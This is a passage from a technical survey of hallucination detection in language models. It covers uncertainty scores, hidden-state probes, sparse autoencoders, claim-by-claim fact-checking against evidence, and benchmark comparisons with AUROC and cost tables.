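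In a trial on continuations by LLaMA 2 13B Chat, a classifier using the last token at the last layer matched the automatic labels 71% of the time. Averaging over all tokens gave 70% at the last layer and 65% at the first. Su and colleagues then had people check more than 3,000 sentences from six models, and reported that MIND beat the existing methods. SAPLMA's area under the curve was 0.17 to 0.28 below that of SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant for all six. A later benchmark, *OpenHalDet* (2026), trains its version of MIND on labelled answers, so its results don't test the Wikipedia labels.

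EigenScore, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, needs no training. Like semantic entropy, it measures how much several sampled answers differ, but it compares their hidden states instead of their text. It takes the last token's hidden state at the middle layer for each of K answers, and computes a K-by-K matrix Σ of how strongly each pair of vectors is related. The score is

EigenScore = (1/K) × log det(Σ + αI)

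where I is the identity matrix and α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero. This equals the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how far the vectors spread in different directions. Take two answers whose vectors have length 1 after centring. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001 and the score is −3.1. If they are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0, which indicates a higher risk.

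With ten answers per question from LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on conversational questions about a passage and 0.82 on SQuAD. The next best method, which compares the wording of the answers, scored 0.75 on both. On trivia with one- or two-word answers, perplexity was slightly better than EigenScore (0.84 against 0.83), so the hidden states mainly helped with longer answers. Chen and colleagues also tried to make repeated fabrications vary by clipping extreme values in the hidden states, but this raised the AUROC by at most 0.02. EigenScore also doesn't reduce the computation needed to sample the answers.

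Contrast-consistent search, from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaces labels with a rule of logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the software adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another and records both hidden states. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from the first and the average "No" state from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. The probe then assigns each copy a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

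loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, this probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Prompts full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe stayed above 80%. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. The method also works only on questions with two possible answers, which excludes most of what a chatbot writes.

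### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Kossen and colleagues use semantic entropy as the training label. For each training question, the model writes one answer and they save a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers from the model, compute the semantic entropy of those ten, and label it high or low. A linear probe learns to predict that label from the saved hidden state. The trained probe needs only one answer per question, and training it doesn't require knowing which answers were correct.

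The probes recovered the label with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. In one check, adding a passage that contained the answer raised LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its true semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no such passages.

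Kossen and colleagues also compared their probes with ordinary probes trained on correctness. The two kinds detected hallucinations about equally well on tasks used in training. On other tasks, the semantic entropy probes had AUROCs 0.02 to 0.11 higher, though they did worse than sampling ten answers. Like sampling, they must also miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, because their training labels mark these answers as safe.

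*SEReDeEP* (2025) adds these probes to ReDeEP, a method for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. ReDeEP uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, to estimate whether an answer relies on the documents or on what the model learned in training.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

The probes discussed so far give one score per answer or statement. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token, so software can highlight an invented name, date or citation as soon as the model writes it. They chose entities because these have clear boundaries, while a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

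The training data consisted of long, detailed answers that models wrote about people, court cases, science and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labeled each entity in the answers as supported or not. A linear probe near the end of the network learned to predict these labels for each token. Training gradually shifted toward using only the highest token score in each entity, because in "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. A second version also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

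| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data included neither the medical nor the mathematical questions. The mathematics result is surprising because those answers contain few entities to invent. As a side effect, the LoRA additions can change what the model writes. With a penalty on such changes, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B behaved almost the same as before, and detection reached an AUROC of 0.89 on long factual answers.

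These are strong results for a method that runs while the model writes, but it still raises many false alarms. With a threshold that flags 10% of the genuine entities in long factual answers, the best probe catches 72% of the invented ones. If one entity in twenty is invented, just over a quarter of the entities it flags will be inventions. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score rose too high, but when this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The method isn't designed to detect false relations between real things, such as a real judge assigned to the wrong real case.

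### Sparse autoencoders

One number in a hidden state can contribute to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set, with each feature intended to stand for one concept. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 131,072 features, about 30 of them active at a time, to look for hallucinations in Gemma 2 9B.

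They first measure how far each answer's features lie from the average of factual answers. The gap between hallucinated and factual answers grows sharply between layers 23 and 35 of 42. Within those layers, they rank features by how strongly each pushes the model towards the wrong token and away from the right one, and use the top 100 as input to a linear probe. Some of these features are oddly specific, such as one that appears when the model replaces the correct year with 1993.

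They trained the probe on HaluEval, a set of hallucinated and factual answers, and also tested it on trivia that wasn't in its training data. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method | HaluEval | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |

HalluSAE's score fell by 0.12 on the new questions, and its lead over an earlier method, HaloScope, shrank to less than 0.02. The HaluEval test had only 360 answers, half of them with wrong numbers or names, and all the results come from one model.

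More complex detectors may also be unnecessary. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied paired examples in three models of about 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the usable signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, and detection fell to chance when they removed it. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complex designs clearly beat it. Paired examples are easier to classify than ordinary text, so more complex methods may still have an advantage there.

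### What does a probe actually read?

A probe can score well by picking up anything that correlates with truth in its training data. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* for contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on two copies of each question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it gives the "Yes" copy 1 and the "No" copy 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth.

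Probes also pick up features other than the intended one in practice. Researchers gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

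Training a probe on labels solves the banana problem, because a random word doesn't correlate with the labels. But the probe can still learn other properties that do, such as the type of question. Kossen and colleagues noticed that their probe did suspiciously well on biomedical questions, even in early layers. Many of those were yes-or-no questions, which limit how much the answers can vary, so the probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

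Wording can also affect what a probe learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained only on affirmative statements learned a mixture of truth and grammatical form, and adding negated statements separated the two. The paper itself focuses on probes trained only on truthful answers, where the correct answer and the model's answer are always the same, so the probe may learn to track either. In a game where the model had instructions to lie, these probes didn't rank the lies consistently. They followed the correct answer at middle layers, but their readings were reversed at later layers.

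Probes pick up something besides a model's confidence, which token probabilities could measure just as well, and they help most with the confident errors that sampling misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes on the half of the questions where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, 39% of those confident answers were wrong, and two kinds of probe beat the models' own confidence by medians of 0.18 and 0.30 in AUROC. The probes added little on datasets where 74% to 83% of the confident answers were right. *Not One Belief* mentions a related finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a correctness probe reads is almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence.

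A probe of a model's internal states doesn't necessarily detect truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its own truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Probes may also track familiarity. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) estimates risk from the question alone and finds that unfamiliar names and terms, such as "amniotes", have an outsized effect. A probe that uses only the question can be useful, but it can't measure whether an answer is true, because it gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score.

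### New topics and other models

If probes detect one general signal of truth, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about inventions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in LLaMA 2 7B Chat in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*. For each of SAPLMA's six topics, they subtracted the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones, then compared the resulting directions. The cosine similarity between pairs of topics ranged from 0.25 to 0.70, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

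Zhang and colleagues' method, PRISM, puts the statement inside a question, such as "Is the above statement correct?", before reading the hidden state. The similarities rose to between 0.73 and 0.85, and they report that existing probes worked considerably better on new domains as a result. PRISM resembles P(True) but uses a trained probe instead of the token probability. But they chose the final wording using labelled statements from all six topics, so those topics weren't entirely new when used as tests.

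Other work also finds that the signal depends on the topic. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons in six fields and five models, tested each in every field, and concluded that different fields involve different neurons. Answer length also matters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 in AUROC on trivia, while probes trained on trivia were about 0.10 behind on long answers. Long text is therefore the better choice when only one set of labels can be collected.

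Transfer between models works better than these results suggest. When Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read the others' text, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better throughout. *Grounding Probes* (2026) builds on the same idea, using a separate "observer" model to check answers based on retrieved documents. Its probe scored 0.894 on RAGTruth as a whole but averaged 0.859 across the separate tasks. Hallucination rates differ between tasks, so part of the pooled score comes from telling the tasks apart.

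An observer model can check text from a closed chatbot, although the probe works only with the observer it was trained on. The observer's success also weakens the idea that probes detect a model "knowing" that it is making something up. The observer didn't write the text, so its hidden states can only reflect how well the text fits the supplied documents and what the observer has learned.

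## How can a text be checked against evidence?

Uncertainty scores and probes rely on signals from a language model. Another approach is to compare the text with a source outside the model, such as an encyclopedia, search results or a document supplied by the user. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for biographies written by language models. One biography describes Jonathan Haagensen as a Brazilian actor, model and musician who grew up in the Vidigal favela and played Cabeleira in Fernando Meirelles's film *City of God* (2002). It adds that the film received four Academy Award nominations. Checking a text like this usually takes five steps.

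1. Split the text into single claims. A language model might turn this one into nine, starting with "Haagensen is Brazilian" and "Haagensen is an actor" and ending with "The film received four Academy Award nominations".
2. Make each claim understandable alone. In the last claim, "the film" becomes "the film *City of God*", since a search for the original wording could return any film.
3. Retrieve evidence. The software looks up a Wikipedia page, or sends a query to a search engine and keeps the top results.
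4. Judge support. A language model acting as the judge reads the claim with its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. Combine the verdicts. The usual score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

The claim about the nominations is true, but SAFE, a well-known system of this kind, rejected it. Its searches kept returning the same snippet from a film database, "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA", and the judge interpreted this as 50 Academy Award nominations. Zhao and colleagues' own system, BAFE, ran one search, and the results included a Wikipedia snippet with the right number. If the other eight claims pass, SAFE's error lowers the biography's score from 100% to 89%.

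### FActScore and SAFE

Later checks of this kind follow the method in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It divides the number of supported claims in each answer by the total number of claims, then averages over the answers, leaving out prompts that the model declined to answer. The method scores claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

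People first checked biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per text. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored only 71.5%. Its citations did not help readers spot unsupported sentences, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation.

An automated version replaces the people with a language model, and its accuracy depends heavily on the evidence. When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it gave an older model, InstructGPT, a score of 82.1%, almost twice the human figure of 42.5%. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, it gave 47.6%, and most of its remaining mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. For each of the three models, some version of the automated check came within 2 points of the human score. However, false alarms and misses cancel out in an average, so the close match is weak evidence that any individual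 verdict is right.

Factual precision also rewards short answers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's precision fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. F1@K, a measure that *HalluLens* (2025) describes, therefore adds recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of claims readers would want, up to a maximum of 1. If K is 64, an answer with 32 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67.

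SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, appeared in 2024 and checks claims with Google searches instead of a single Wikipedia page. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, drops irrelevant claims and runs five searches for each of the rest. BAFE tries Wikipedia first and runs one web search for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues compared the verdicts of all three systems with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims.

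| System | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

The comparison is a little unfair to FActScore, because the people could use the whole internet and FActScore is only meant to measure agreement with its source. The claims also came from just 18 biographies. Still, the extra searches didn't help here, since five searches did worse than one that used Wikipedia.

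*FIRE* (2024) also saves money, by using a judge that either gives a verdict or searches again after each step. With GPT-4o-mini, checking 559 claims cost $0.34 and took 1.25 hours, compared with $3.36 and 4.25 hours for SAFE. With GPT-4o, the two were about equally accurate.

### Errors from splitting

Current language models rarely distort a text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), one of 410 manually checked claims misrepresented the original answer. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text.

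Missing context is harder to fix, because a claim can look complete and still lead to the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about Miller, "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A splitter might shorten this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search could then find support for the claim in evidence about a John Miller who designs buildings. They took claims from four splitting methods, added all the missing context to each claim, and checked it again with Google results. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13% of the claims, depending on the method.

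Their own method, Claimify, first discards the unverifiable parts of a sentence. It then looks for ambiguity, and if the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning, it extracts no claims from that sentence. The source text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims, meaning that they had to be true if the text was. VeriScore, an earlier method, did equally well on that test but captured only 56% of the verifiable information, against 88% for Claimify. The judge never checks claims that the splitter leaves out, so an incomplete set can hide a hallucination.

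Adding context to a claim can make it less faithful to the original text. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore's claims were the most self-contained, but that the original text entailed them less often than it entailed other methods' claims. Splitting text very finely also adds noise, so *ElementCheck* (2026) breaks a sentence down further only when it is too complex to check as it is.

The splitter can correct a hallucination before anyone checks it. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) changed a year in each of 176 biographies and had Qwen2.5-7B split them into claims. When Yen told the model to correct any mistakes, 4.3% of all claims contradicted the biography, typically because the model had restored the real year. With other prompts, the rate was between 0.2% and 0.5%, and most of the cases that Yen inspected under ordinary splitting prompts were false alarms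 or garbled fragments, such as "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet". The problem is therefore easy to avoid by not asking the model for corrections.

### Errors from retrieval and judgement

A verdict can be wrong because the search missed the evidence or because the judge misused it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by tracing the evidence for 293 claims, some based on Wikipedia and others taken from real-world fact-checks. The judge was a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

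The first tests used small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. A single search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Even so, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false, and in 33 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. In 15 of the 33, the judge itself did not reach a decision. For example, it did not divide two numbers to check a percentage. In the other 18, the judge gave a verdict but the software's safety rules overturned it. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's written reasoning correctly rejected this, but its verdict was "supported", and the rule that detected the mismatch could only replace the verdict with "not enough information".

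Pavlíček and colleagues then searched the full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. On the Wikipedia claims, the judge did about as well as before when there was evidence to find, but worse on the 65 claims without sufficient evidence. It had correctly given no verdict on 49 of those, and now did so on only 14, apparently because pages on the right subject were enough to produce a verdict. For the real-world claims, the more likely cause is missing evidence, since one search rarely found all the pages that the human fact-checkers had cited. An agent that planned its own searches made about 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of one, with no clear gain in accuracy.

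Judges were also too strict in other recent tests. *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims from peer reviews, inspected 150 errors on claims drawn from the papers themselves. In 55% of these, the judge had the right passage but rejected the claim because a small detail, such as an exact count, was missing. In 36%, retrieval had missed the passage. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B often rejected claims with rounded numbers until a new prompt allowed small differences. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested two smaller judges that accepted few false claims but also rejected many true ones. ChatGPT had the opposite bias in 2023, so measuring both kinds of error is worthwhile for each new judge.

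A judge may also have learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the text. If both have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a judge working from memory will approve the mistake. Retrieved evidence should prevent this, but only if the judge uses it. When *FIRE* took search away from GPT-4o, the F1 for false claims fell from 0.68 to 0.57 on one set of questions but rose slightly on two others. On those two sets, the judge relied mostly on its memory, so a good score there is little evidence that it would catch mistakes when its memory is wrong.

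Choosing a judge from a different model family should help, because many repeated errors are specific to one model. It won't remove misconceptions that are common in training data, which Tan and colleagues suggest are one cause of repeated errors. Judges from different families can also fail on the same claims. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight families identical evidence, at least seven declined to decide on 26 of the 215 true or false claims. The researchers hadn't confirmed that the evidence was complete, so some of those refusals may have been right.

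### Checking against a supplied source

When a model summarises a document or answers from retrieved pages, the source is already available, and the check is whether the text is faithful to it. For an image caption, the source is the picture, and an object detector can provide evidence of which objects it contains.

The oldest common method uses an entailment model, like the one in SelfCheckGPT, with the source as the first text and the claim as the second. If the source says a film came out in 2002, it entails "the film came out in the 2000s", contradicts "the film came out in 2004", and neither entails nor contradicts "the film was a success". A strict hallucination detector flags the last two claims.

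Entailment models are small, need little compute, and detect plain contradictions well. On Yen's altered biographies, one model separated claims with the restored year from claims with the altered year almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. Entailment models are less accurate when the meaning depends on context. Metropolitansky and Larson compared an entailment model's outputs with their own labels for 80 claims. The outputs differed from the labels on 32 claims in one set-up and 12 in another, while those of a prompted GPT-4o differed on five.

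Long sources need another step. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) has a language model check each claim against the source chunk by chunk, then against the whole source. The component that splits the answer into claims has no access to the source, so it can't adjust them to match, and it must keep words such as "not", whose loss could reverse a claim. The method flags the whole answer if any claim is unfaithful, which suits cautious uses but raises the number of false alarms. If the language model wrongly rejects 2% of faithful claims, independently of one another, it will flag 45% of perfectly faithful answers with 30 claims.

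A span tagger marks unsupported words directly, without splitting the answer first. *LettuceDetect* (2025), for example, reads the source, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Neighbouring unsupported tokens form a span, such as a wrong date.

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) extended this to computer code and the output of programming tools. They made training examples by taking correct answers and having a language model propose small replacements, such as a method name that doesn't exist. Software then made the replacements, so the positions of the wrong characters were known exactly. They trained a 307-million-parameter tagger and a 2-billion-parameter language model that writes out the unsupported spans. The table compares their character-level F1 with that of a large language model prompted as a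 judge.

| Method | Wikipedia | Tool output | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 2B model | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Trained 307M tagger | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Prompted gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The judge is about 60 times the size of the better trained model and did worse on all three. On code, large judges tended to flag correct new lines because those lines weren't in the source, when they should have checked whether the lines followed from the request. Hallucination detectors built for documents made the same mistake. MiniCheck-7B caught every hallucinated answer with a precision of 0.50, but half of the test answers were hallucinated, so it must have flagged nearly every answer.

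Some of the trained models' lead comes from training on the same kind of planted errors as in the test, but probably not all of it, since the 2025 version of LettuceDetect also beat a prompted GPT-4-turbo on RAGTruth, whose errors are natural. For a fixed task with enough training examples, a small trained model seems better. A prompted judge is easier to set up for a new task, but its false alarms need checking first.

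### True claims that the source doesn't contain

A judge that checks whether a text is faithful to its source must reject a true claim if the source doesn't support it. Zhao and colleagues found a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that said Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, and Wikipedia's page about the film confirms it, but FActScore counted the claim as an error because Flaherty's page doesn't support it. The same verdict would be correct if the text were a summary of Flaherty's page.

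If no source confirms or contradicts a claim, whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard clear, but acknowledge that others disagree. Their example is an idea for a research paper, which nobody can look up but which may be sensible. A system that reports "contradicted" and "not found" separately at least lets the user decide how to treat unverifiable claims.

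### Evidence compared with uncertainty and probes

Evidence is most useful against errors that a model makes consistently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes hallucinate with high certainty even when they can give the right answer, and repeat the same hallucination in different settings. Sampling more answers won't expose these errors. In an earlier run of Yen's experiment, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.51 on the altered biographies because the model restored the same year each time. Evidence can also expose false links between real things, which Obeso and colleagues' entity probes don't target.

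Uncertainty estimates and probes have an advantage over retrieval when there is nothing to retrieve. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which showed without any web page that it was guessing. These methods can also help when the source is wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page which stated that the film *Kick* had brought its director several debut awards, although a table on the page listed only one. A judge that retrieved only that sentence would approve the error. Sampling or a probe might still catch it, unless the model that wrote the text had copied or learned the same sentence. Probes are also fast enough to flag a name as the model writes it, while SAFE needs almost half an hour to check a biography.

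The two approaches can be combined. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a language model over an answer with and without the retrieved documents and compares the model's hidden states. Tokens on which the documents had little effect are more likely to be unsupported. The method also follows information from the documents through earlier tokens, since a later word may depend on the documents only indirectly. Another combination is to look up only the claims that seem uncertain, much as *FIRE* searches only when the judge can't yet decide. This avoids most of the searches but misses confident errors, which most need looking up.

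## How well do hallucination detectors for text work under controlled tests?

Most of the scores so far come from researchers testing their own methods on datasets and models they chose. Two comparisons from 2026 each put many methods through the same tests. *PARALLAX* tested 22 methods on six datasets, and *OpenHalDet* tested 16 methods on 17 datasets. They used open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the closed models behind the leading chatbots.

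Probes trained on labelled answers performed best in both comparisons. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, almost every method performed at chance in one comparison, but some methods reached AUROCs of around 0.8 in the other.

### How the test sets were made

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts test sets by provenance, typology and granularity. Provenance is where the errors come from. Natural errors arise while a model does an ordinary task. Semi-natural errors arise because someone made them more likely, for example by removing the passage that held the answer. Synthetic errors are created on purpose by a person or program. Typology is the set of error types that the labels distinguish, and granularity is the unit that carries a label, such as a whole answer, a claim or a span of words.

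TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite a common misconception. *OpenHalDet* gives the example of a question asking for the richest person who didn't finish high school. Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg are the tempting wrong answers (they left university, not school), and Amancio Ortega is an accepted correct answer. The dataset supplies true and false reference answers. *PARALLAX* tested the methods on one of each per question, while *OpenHalDet* had the models write their own answers.

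HaluEval has 35,000 examples of question answering, dialogue and summarisation, according to *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026). HaluEval is mostly synthetic. ChatGPT wrote hallucinated answers to go with the correct ones, and a filter then selected among them. The labels show only whether an answer is hallucinated, so they don't distinguish contradictions of the source from unsupported additions.

RAGTruth contains natural errors that language models made while answering from retrieved documents under ordinary conditions. Human experts marked the wrong words using four labels, which distinguish conflicts with the source from "baseless" additions, and evident errors from subtle ones.

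HaluBench covers questions from several fields. According to *PARALLAX*, models answered them freely, and a judge model from Patronus AI marked each answer pass or fail. Some results below cast doubt on how natural the answers are.

### A shortcut in HaluEval

False answers written on purpose may differ from correct ones in ways unrelated to truth. *PARALLAX* measures this with a control called TXTEMB, which turns each text into a list of word weights. A word gets more weight if it is frequent in that text but rare in others. TXTEMB computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, which is 1 if the weighted words match and 0 if the texts share no words. It uses no information from inside the language model, but it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

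In all four of these tests, the prompt contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer, so a probe could pick up the relationship between the two texts from the hidden states. One method compared the hidden states just before and just after the answer and scored a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval. The study discounts any method that scores within 0.05 of TXTEMB on the same data.

That rule is crude because TXTEMB has access to the reference answer, which a hallucination detector in normal use doesn't, and because two methods can get the same score for different reasons. A rerun with a new probe called DRIFT gives better evidence. DRIFT takes hidden states from four of the later layers and averages each over the answer's tokens. It then computes the differences between every pair of layers and feeds them, with two measures of their size and direction, to a logistic regression. For Llama 3.3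 70B, this produces 49,164 numbers per answer. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

The ready-made answers are clearly easier to classify, but the drop doesn't prove that word overlap was the cause. A model's own mistakes may instead be subtler than the ones ChatGPT wrote. Whatever the cause, high scores on HaluEval's ready-made answers, such as HalluSAE's 0.93, are weak evidence that a detector works until they are repeated on free answers.

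Detectors can still detect some hallucinations in answers that a model writes freely. *OpenHalDet* also had Llama 3.3 70B answer HaluEval's questions itself, and SAPLMA, the supervised probe from 2023, scored 0.80. The problem is more in how researchers use the dataset than in its questions.

### Trained probes on HaluBench

On HaluBench, the probes SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B. Methods that need no labels did much worse. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54, EigenScore 0.50 and P(True) 0.60. The pattern held across twelve models from six families, where the two probes each averaged 0.88 and SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56.

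DRIFT's layer differences seem to add nothing, since a simpler version that concatenated the hidden states from the same layers also averaged 0.88. This fits Lee, Seo and Lim's finding that elaborate probes rarely beat logistic regression. Depth mattered more. A probe 20% of the way through the network scored 0.74, and one at 85% scored 0.90.

Several results in *PARALLAX* suggest that HaluBench has the same shortcut as HaluEval, although the paper treats HaluBench as free of it. TXTEMB scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, although a diagram in the same paper puts it at about 0.50. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench and only 0.51 on RAGTruth, so HaluBench seems to resemble HaluEval more than it resembles natural answers. DRIFT also needed just 20 training examples to do about as well on HaluBench as it did with the full set, as one would expect if the two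 classes differ in some obvious way. The probes beat TXTEMB by about 0.14, so they detect something besides word overlap, but their score of 0.91 is probably too optimistic for ordinary use.

The result was the opposite on RAGTruth, where DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The paper puts all 22 methods between 0.43 and 0.57 and calls RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for methods that read hidden states. But its own results include two scores outside that range, 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers.

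The second exception would be an important success if it held up, but the same probe scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes this to models repeating popular myths consistently, so that low variation signals an error there. Tan and colleagues did find that models repeat some errors, but a probe trained with labels from TruthfulQA should have learned to treat low variation as a sign of error.

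DRIFT's score on the medical questions is also inconsistent, at 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another, so the individual numbers deserve some caution. The trained probes' lead on HaluBench is more reliable because it appeared in all twelve models.

### A wider comparison, with costs

*OpenHalDet* covers more kinds of task, including summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Each model writes its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini compares them with reference answers and labels each one correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The scoring leaves out abstentions. All methods use the same stored answers, and those that need samples use the same five extra answers per question. Probes train on 60% of each dataset and are tested on a held-out 20%.

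The table gives AUROCs averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The compute figures are for up to 100 examples with the 3B model on one GPU, and don't include generating the original answers.

| Access needed | Method | Questions | Retrieved documents | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use | Seconds per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 11 |
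| Text | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 441 |
| Probabilities | Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Probabilities | P(True) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 174 |
| Probabilities | Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 444 |
| Hidden states | EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 434 |
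| Hidden states and labels | SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Hidden states and labels | MIND | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 84 |

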